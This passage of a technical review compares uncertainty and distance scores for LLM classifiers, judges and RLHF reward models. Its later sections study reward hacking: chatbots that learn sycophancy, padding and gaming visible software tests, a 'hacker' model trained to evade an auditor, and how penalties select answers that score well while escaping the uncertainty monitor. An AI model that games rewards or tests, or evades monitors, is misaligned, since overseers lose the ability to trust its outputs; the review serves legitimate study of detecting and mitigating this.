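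Distance's remaining advantage on MRPC was mostly among confident verdicts. The classifier was right 88.4% of the time. If people corrected the 20% of verdicts that the best distance method ranked as most uncertain, accuracy would rise to 95.2%, compared with 94.7% for softmax. If they corrected 40%, it would rise to 98.5%, compared with 96.8%. The 60% of verdicts that softmax ranked as safest therefore contained about twice as many errors as the 60% that the distance method ranked as safest. The test sentences came from the same source as the training data, so distance was not finding these errors by recognizing a new kind of text.

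### Hybrid scores

A year later, much the same group tested tasks on which people often disagree. In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) argue that distance fails to flag ambiguous inputs close to the training data and that softmax confidence fails to flag unfamiliar ones, so they combine the two in a hybrid score.

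Distances and probabilities have different scales, so the method converts each to a rank within a reference dataset. If an input is very close to the training data, the hybrid uses only its softmax rank. For all other inputs it takes a weighted average:

$$U = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{distance}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{softmax}}$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$ and the cut-off for "very close" using labelled validation data. Suppose there are 1,000 reference conversations, with rank 1,000 the most uncertain, and $\alpha = 0.5$. A Swahili conversation that ranks 990th on distance and 200th on softmax gets a combined score of 595. An ordinary English conversation that ranks 400th on distance and 200th on softmax gets 300. The Swahili conversation now scores higher than the English one, but a monitor that flagged only scores above 900 would still miss it, because averaging a high rank on one measure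 with a low rank on the other gives a middling score.

The table gives the results for ELECTRA, again as areas under the risk-coverage curve. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox (toxicity) | 27 | 12 | 11 |
| ToxiGen (mostly implicit hate) | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | 112 | 101 | 95 |
| Twitter (hate and offensive language) | 887 | 913 | 878 |
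| ImplicitHate | 380 | 386 | 386 |
| Newsgroup topics | 433 | 436 | 383 |
| Film reviews (5 labels) | 446 | 459 | 434 |
| Amazon reviews | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 |

Distance alone beat softmax on three of the eight datasets, and the hybrid beat both on six. With BERT, distance alone beat softmax on five, and the hybrid was again best on six. Several of the gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. The newsgroup result is the most informative. The two scores did about equally well alone, but the hybrid reduced the area by 12%, so each must have ranked some errors better than the other did.

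Distance did worse than softmax with both models on the Twitter test set, which consists of posts that annotators strongly disagreed about. We would expect this if most of the errors came from ambiguity.

The hybrid's gains were not larger on less familiar test data. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured familiarity by training a classifier to tell test embeddings from training embeddings, so a higher F1 meant less familiar data. They used a version of the hybrid built on DDU, the density score that gives each class its own covariance matrix. This version improved on the better of its two components by 4% to 11% on the four datasets where F1 was 0.08 or less, and by less than 2% on the three where F1 was at least 0.66.

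They suggest that when the data have shifted a lot, most errors come from unfamiliar inputs, which distance already handles well. The Amazon reviews don't fit this explanation, because they had the highest F1, 0.75, yet distance alone did a third worse than softmax. F1 is also an unreliable measure of shift, because it depends on the relative sizes of the two sets. If 60% of the texts came from the test set, a classifier that labelled everything "test" would also get 0.75.

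The hybrid added less than 5% to the running time, while an ensemble added 400%. But on ImplicitHate and the Amazon reviews, only the ensemble clearly beat softmax.

### The benchmark on images

Jaeger and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind, in the same study where they criticized tests that ignore whether the classifier is right. They tested softmax confidence against scores from four research fields on six image datasets, and no other score beat it across the range of conditions. The table gives AURC (lower is better) for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

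| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Corrupted, for example by blur or noise | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New subtypes of known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| New classes, house numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

Distance beat the classifier's own confidence only on images that belonged to none of the known classes, and not always then. Most unfamiliar inputs to an LLM classifier are more like those in the second and third rows, since one of its labels still applies. The benchmark therefore suggests that a guard's own confidence should beat distance on such inputs. But the image results apply only loosely to LLM classifiers. Distance did worse than confidence on familiar images but better on familiar sentences in the 2022 experiments, so its value depends on the model and the task.

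Rounding can also make softmax look worse than it is. When a classifier is very confident, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1, so many verdicts share the same top confidence. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that the AUROC for error was 0.949 when they computed probabilities at 64-bit precision, 0.859 at the usual 32 bits and 0.693 at 16 bits. In the standard 16-bit format, a guard's scores of 9 and 15 both become a probability of 1. Ranking verdicts by the score itself, before the sigmoid, avoids the problem. The text comparisons used one minus the highest probability, which is subject to this rounding, so their softmax baseline may have performed worse as a result.

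### Larger language models

In the AdUE experiments on LLaMA-2-7B, softmax confidence predicted errors much better than Mahalanobis distance did, but Zabolotnyi and colleagues didn't combine the two. When Feng and colleagues did, their guard caught more unfamiliar failures. Distance can therefore add something even if it predicts errors poorly on its own. But they measured only how many unsafe conversations the guard caught, so we don't know how well the combination ranks errors when false alarms are included as well as misses.

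For a judge that writes its verdict as a letter, the natural measure of confidence is the probability it assigns to that letter. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested this measure on 14 chat models answering multiple-choice questions from five datasets. Most of the models were overconfident, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. The probabilities still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in more accurate models (the correlation was 0.83).

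| Model | Accuracy | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

A miscalibrated probability is enough to decide when a model should abstain, because the developer can choose the threshold from labelled examples. Plaut and colleagues used 20 labelled examples. They gave each model one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining, and reported the total as a percentage of the maximum. Abstention raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2.

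These models are now old, and results from newer ones don't clearly continue the trend. In a 2026 test on MMLU questions, the entropy of OLMo-3 7B's answers had an AUROC of 0.503, close to chance, although the model was right 56% of the time. Campos and colleagues also found that when two more recent models judged their own programs, the probability of the verdict token only weakly indicated whether the judgement was correct. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable judge has informative probabilities, although the tasks differ, so these results don't show that newer models' probabilities are worse.

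Reasoning can also make the final probability misleading, because it has usually settled the verdict before the judge writes it. Suppose ten runs of a judge each end with 99% confidence, but seven find an error in a solution and three don't. Averaged over the runs, the probability of an error is about 70%. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, measured uncertainty by the entropy of this average. When a 72-billion-parameter model checked 1,152 steps of mathematical solutions, this measure detected its mistakes with an AUROC of 0.680. A simpler entropy, based on the probabilities of all the generated tokens, scored 0.408, which is worse than guessing. Averaging requires the judge to generate ten chains of reasoning for every step.

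### The missing baseline for routing

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues compared routing by Gaussian-process uncertainty only with random routing, so those experiments do not show whether it beats routing by the preference model's own confidence. Routing by confidence would need no extra computation and would send the judge the pairs whose estimated difference in quality, $g$, is closest to zero.

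The two rules can choose different pairs. With a threshold of 1.3 on the uncertainty $u$, a pair with $g = 0.2$ and $u = 1.2$ stays with the preference model, although its predicted winner has a probability of only 54%. A pair with $g = 2.8$ and $u = 1.4$ goes to the judge, although its predicted winner has a probability of 88%.

Xu and colleagues ignore $g$ because they take a small margin as a sign that people disagree. That is plausible for matters of taste, but the benchmarks include mathematics and code, where one answer is wrong. A small margin on these tasks may just mean that the preference model can't evaluate a solution that DeepSeek-R1 can.

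Small margins are not always a good guide either, as *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found for LLM judges. A direct test would select equal numbers of pairs to send on by $u$, by the size of $g$, and by the size of $g/u$, which combines the two. If $g/u$ did no better than $g$, the Gaussian process would add nothing to the preference model's own confidence.

### Asking the judge, or a second model

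The confidence that an LLM judge states in words can be badly misleading. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave the model gpt-5.6-terra descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and asked it to predict how 100 rolls would turn out. Lail knew each die's true bias and so could measure the judge's error exactly. With uninformative descriptions, the judge's average error was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100. With the most informative descriptions, its error was 0.007 and its confidence was 15. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors (a rank correlation of 0.22). Stated confidence did predict error somewhat for the judges that Radharapu and colleagues tested, so the failure may depend on the task.

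Lail proposes estimating how many human labels the judge's prediction is worth. If the judge predicts that 60% of annotators would choose a label, and its prediction is worth five labels, the method counts it as three votes for that label and two against. It then adds the real labels to the count. The total number of votes determines the epistemic uncertainty, and how they split determines most of the aleatoric uncertainty. A regression estimates how many labels a prediction is worth, using several features that include the distance from the input's embedding to those of labelled inputs.

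On 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, Lail compared rules for choosing which tenth of the pairs to send to experts. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3. The regression had valued nearly every prediction at about five labels, so embedding distance contributed almost nothing. Separating epistemic uncertainty from the rest clearly helped, but this experiment gives no evidence that distance is a good way to do it.

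A second model can catch confident errors that the first model's probabilities don't reveal. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have another model read the question and the first model's answer, then measure how improbable it finds the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

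Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $p_v$ is the probability the second model gives that token. For a one-letter answer, a probability of 0.8 gives a value of 1.25 and a probability of 0.05 gives 20.

On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-3 7B, whose own entropy was useless, the AUROC was 0.896. But when Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the score had an AUROC of 0.772, lower than the 0.885 for Llama's perplexity on its own answer.

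The method needs no labels or training data, but the second model has to process the whole input. If the two models are the same size, this roughly doubles the computation for a guard's verdict, whereas calculating a distance adds almost nothing. In the OLMo example, the second model was also more accurate (72% against 56%). When the verdict is a single letter, a developer can read the second model's choice from the same pass, and might do better to use that verdict instead.

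## Whether the signal holds when a model is trained against the classifier

Most tests of uncertainty scores use a fixed set of inputs. In RLHF, a chatbot writes the inputs, and training changes the chatbot so that the reward model rates its answers higher. An uncertainty score then has to work on answers that training has selected for high ratings.

### How training finds a reward model's errors

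Suppose a reward model's score for each answer is the answer's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed across answers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The average error across all answers is 0. Among answers that score 4, the average error is 2, because quality and error contribute equally to the score on average. Training for high scores therefore favours overrated answers, even if the reward model is right on average.

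In this example, true quality still rises with the score. It can fall if the easiest way to raise the score further makes answers worse, such as by padding them. Reward overoptimization, also called reward hacking, occurs when the score keeps rising during training while true quality levels off or falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with demonstrating the effect by using a stronger "gold" reward model to check the results. The usual defence is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the chatbot's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

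Overoptimization could make an embedding score more useful or less. If the chatbot raises its classifier scores by repeating the same advice about descaling a kettle six times, its answers are unlike any that annotators compared, and their embeddings may move away from the training data. But if annotators often preferred agreeable answers, the training data contain many of them, and an agreeable wrong answer can get a high classifier score while its embedding stays close to the training data, so the embedding score would miss the error.

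### The confidence width during a training run

In March 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested their confidence width on Anthropic HH, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, and TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each dataset, they trained a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model on human comparisons and used it to relabel the dataset. They flipped 30% of the new labels at random and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the result. This smaller model was right on 69% of held-out comparisons for HH and 76% for TL;DR.

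They then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot against the smaller reward model for 1,500 steps, without a KL penalty, to make overoptimization as severe as possible. Every ten steps they logged the chatbot's answers, both models' scores and the width. The smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell, and the width grew with the gap between the two scores.

An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, with about the same total size, tracked the gap less well. On TL;DR its uncertainty did not rise steadily with the gap, even with five models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller models captured the preferences poorly. A Gaussian process built from 2,000 training examples did about as well as the width on HH, but on TL;DR its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the two scores still agreed.

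### A correlation that time alone could produce

Width and gap both rose during training, so they would be correlated across the run even if width could not identify the overrated answers at any given step. Suppose the average width rises evenly from 1 to 3 and the average gap from 0 to 4. Within each step, width and gap are unrelated and have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6. The correlation across all the answers in the run is still 0.79. It rises to 1 if we first average the answers at each step, but the number of training steps would predict the average gap equally well.

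A correlation of this kind is enough to decide when to stop training, because a rising average width is a sign that the scores are becoming less reliable. Deciding which answers to reinforce also requires the width to be larger for overrated answers than for others written at the same stage. The chatbot learns from differences between rewards, so subtracting the same width from every answer's score would leave the training essentially unchanged.

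Zhang and colleagues don't report the correlation within single training steps. A test of it should compare answers to the same prompt, because the level of a reward model's scores for each prompt is arbitrary. Gleave and Irving found a weak correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error. They used a fixed set of comparisons, so no trend over time could have inflated it.

### A penalty for each answer, or one worst-case head

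Zhang and colleagues used the width in two ways. In the simpler one, they subtracted a multiple of each answer's width from its score, so the reward was $r - \gamma U(h)$.

The other, AdvPO, trains the chatbot against the most pessimistic head in the confidence region. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the chatbot's answers minus the average embedding of a set of reference answers, such as those annotators preferred. The lowest advantage over the references that any head in the region can give is

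$$\min_w\, w^\top g = \hat w^\top g - \beta\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

Penalizing the average embedding is less pessimistic than penalizing each answer separately. Suppose $M$ is the identity matrix, $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the references average to zero, and the chatbot writes two answers with embeddings $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Each answer has a width of 1.41, so the average of the separate penalties is 1.41. The average embedding is $(1, 0)$, so the worst-case penalty is 1. If a head overrates the first answer because of its second coordinate, it underrates the other by the same amount, and the errors cancel in the average.

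The worst-case method can miss rare exploits for the same reason. In effect, it lowers an answer's score by

$$\beta\,\frac{h^\top M^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}}$$

If the chatbot's answers have drifted on average to $g = (0, 2, 0)$, an answer at $(0, 3, 0)$ loses 3 points, but one that uses a new exploit, at $(0, 0, 5)$, loses nothing. A penalty on each answer's own width would take 5 points from the second answer. The worst-case method penalizes the new exploit only when enough answers use it to move the average.

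Zhang and colleagues tested the two methods in practice by training reward models on the human comparisons themselves and restoring the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people settled the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the first method won and lost.

| Comparison | HH: won | HH: lost | TL;DR: won | TL;DR: lost |
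|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width penalty against plain training | 33.5 | 27.0 | 50 | 30 |
| Width penalty against 3B-ensemble penalty | 39.5 | 31.0 | 64 | 26 |
| Worst case against plain training | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75 | 18 |
| Worst case against width penalty | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67 | 30 |
| Worst case against plain training with references | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55 | 39 |
| Worst case against worst case without references | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74 | 17 |

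The evidence for the simple penalty is weak on HH. The penalty won on 67 of the 200 prompts and lost on 54, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The result on TL;DR, with 100 prompts, is more convincing. It is also indirect evidence that the width differs usefully between answers at the same stage, since a uniform penalty would not have helped.

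The worst-case method did better, but much of its advantage on TL;DR came from the reference answers. Its lead over plain training shrank from 57 points to 16 when plain training also used the references. Zhang and colleagues chose the final version of the chatbot by highest validation reward for both methods, but for the worst-case method they also required that the width had not kept rising, so part of the gain may come from stopping at a better time.

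### A retest on other models

In 2026, Ono and colleagues retested the worst-case method on Pythia and Qwen2.5 chatbots. They again replaced human preferences with a gold model, which was GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger chatbots and an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the others. Plain training here scores several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows how often, in percent, the gold model preferred the chatbot's answer to a human-written one.

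| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Plain training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Worst-case head | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
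| Ono and colleagues' method | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The worst-case method beat plain training in four of six comparisons, matched it in one and did worse in one. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, plain training made both chatbots worse than they were at the start. The worst-case method left them at roughly their starting quality, with little improvement. The results for all the trained chatbots are probably optimistic, because Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings using the gold model's verdicts, which a developer would not have. In their timings, the worst-case method made each training step 45% to 53% slower, although computing a width takes very little time.

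Ono and colleagues argue that one shared worst-case head can't separate reliable scores from unreliable ones. Their own method instead considers each answer separately, using the distance to a flipped verdict described earlier, $\Delta_j = |r_j - \bar r| / \lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$. It multiplies the answer's effect on training by

$$1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}$$

Suppose two answers score 0.5 above average and have distances of 0.25 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the factors are 0.6 and −1. Training reinforces the first answer less than usual and discourages the second, even though it also scored above average.

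Ono and colleagues also came closer to testing the signal within a single step. They checked whether the reward model and the gold model agreed on which side of the group average each answer fell, and found more agreement when $\Delta_j$ was large. But the formula's numerator could produce this result even if the embedding contributed nothing, because an answer that scores far above average is less likely to belong below it. The test also used answers from the starting chatbot, before training had changed it.

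As plain training moved the chatbot away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the chatbot's own answers fell towards 50%. Ono and colleagues' method kept it at about 60%. But with the weakest KL penalty they tried, the gold score collapsed under both plain training and their method, so the method doesn't replace that penalty.

### Mahalanobis distance in a compressed embedding

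Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, changed the embedding before measuring distance in it. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses the LLM's last vector to 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from those. For each number, the model produces a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $v$, and training adds random noise of that size. The training loss for a comparison, with $a$ the preferred answer and $b$ the other, is

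$$-\log\sigma(r_a - r_b) + \kappa \sum_{x \in \{a,b\}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(m_x, v_x^2)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big)$$

The second term penalizes the model for encoding information. A coordinate with $m = 0$ and $v = 1$ for every answer is pure noise and adds no penalty. A coordinate with $m = 2$ and $v = 0.5$ adds a penalty of 2.3, or 0.23 with $\kappa = 0.1$, so training keeps it only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to offset the penalty.

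InfoRM is designed to discard some differences between answers, and those it keeps are meant to be the ones that matter to annotators. This is nearly the opposite of the distance-preserving networks designed to prevent feature collapse. The added term also pushes the compressed embeddings towards a normal distribution, which suits the Mahalanobis distance.

Miao and colleagues measured distance from the answers the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. If $d$ normally distributed coordinates describe those answers, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. With 128 coordinates, a typical answer is about 11.3 from the mean, and only 1% are more than 13.0 away. Miao and colleagues flagged answers beyond the 1% cutoff and called the flagged share the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. The earlier version of InfoRM instead measured latent outliers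 with the Cluster Separation Index, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as an early indicator of hacking.

They tested four chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it was severely repetitive, needlessly cautious or far off topic. In their plots, hacked answers had much larger distances than normal answers from the same trained chatbot. A trend across the training run therefore cannot explain the difference, which makes this better evidence than Zhang and colleagues' that a distance can pick out individual bad answers. But the labels cover only hacks that make an answer look odd, so a fluent, agreeable and wrong answer would count as normal.

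The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. On Llama 2 7B, stopping at that point produced a better chatbot than using a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues instead lowered each InfoRM score by a multiple of the distance. Against InfoRM alone, the resulting chatbot's wins exceeded its losses by 15 to 26 percentage points on prompts that invite harmful answers and by 3 to 12 points on ordinary requests for help. Against InfoRM with a KL penalty, the lead was 4 to 6 points on the harmful prompts and 34 to 46 points on the ordinary requests. GPT-4 judged these comparisons too.

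These results don't carry over directly to an ordinary reward model. Miao and colleagues plotted the same kinds of answer in an ordinary model's embedding and found that outliers there "do not reliably indicate reward hacking". They conclude that their methods apply only to InfoRM's compressed embedding. Hacked answers might still stand out in a direction the plot doesn't show, but the result is evidence against using the distance without retraining the reward model. Zhang and colleagues' width did work with an ordinary embedding, though their clearest evidence was for averages over a training run.

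### Answers that score well without raising an alarm

Including an uncertainty score in the reward changes what the chatbot learns to exploit. Suppose three possible answers have these values, and the penalty equals the width.

| Answer | True quality | Score | Width | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 0 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 |

Training favours A without the penalty, but with it favours C, which is the worst of the three but looks familiar. A low width late in a run with the penalty is weak evidence that the scores are right, because training has selected for low widths. A developer who uses the score only to decide when to stop training puts much less pressure on it.

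How often this happens depends on how many overrated answers look familiar. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with a gold model, worst-case training kept the width stable and the gold score stayed high over 1,500 steps, so the chatbot found few such answers.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for exploits by training one chatbot, the "hacker", to get high scores from a fixed reward model while evading a detector. The detector, or "auditor", is a small network that takes as input the vector entering the reward model's head. They trained it to distinguish answers that annotators had preferred from the hacker's suspicious high-scoring answers. They then trained a new chatbot, multiplying each score by a power of the auditor's estimated probability that the answer was genuine.

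The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the chatbot gave in to a user who disagreed with it, and test gaming is how often it exploited visible software tests instead of solving the problem.

| Method | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Plain training | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
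| InfoRM | 43.7% | 206 | 36.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The auditor's success suggests that the final-layer embedding contained information about these exploits that the reward model's own head did not use. Beigi and colleagues say that ensemble disagreement is ineffective against such exploits because the members share the biases of their training data. The table doesn't show how a distance score would have performed, since the InfoRM row uses the compressed reward model without the distance penalty.

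The auditor is more like an error probe than a measure of unfamiliarity, because it is trained on examples of exploits. It depends less on human labels than most probes do, since the hacker supplies the examples. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped to suppress others. However, multiplying the score by a fraction raises an exploitative answer's reward if the score is negative. A multiplier of 0.1, for example, turns a score of −4 into a reward of −0.4. The zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary, so a developer would have to set it before using this method.
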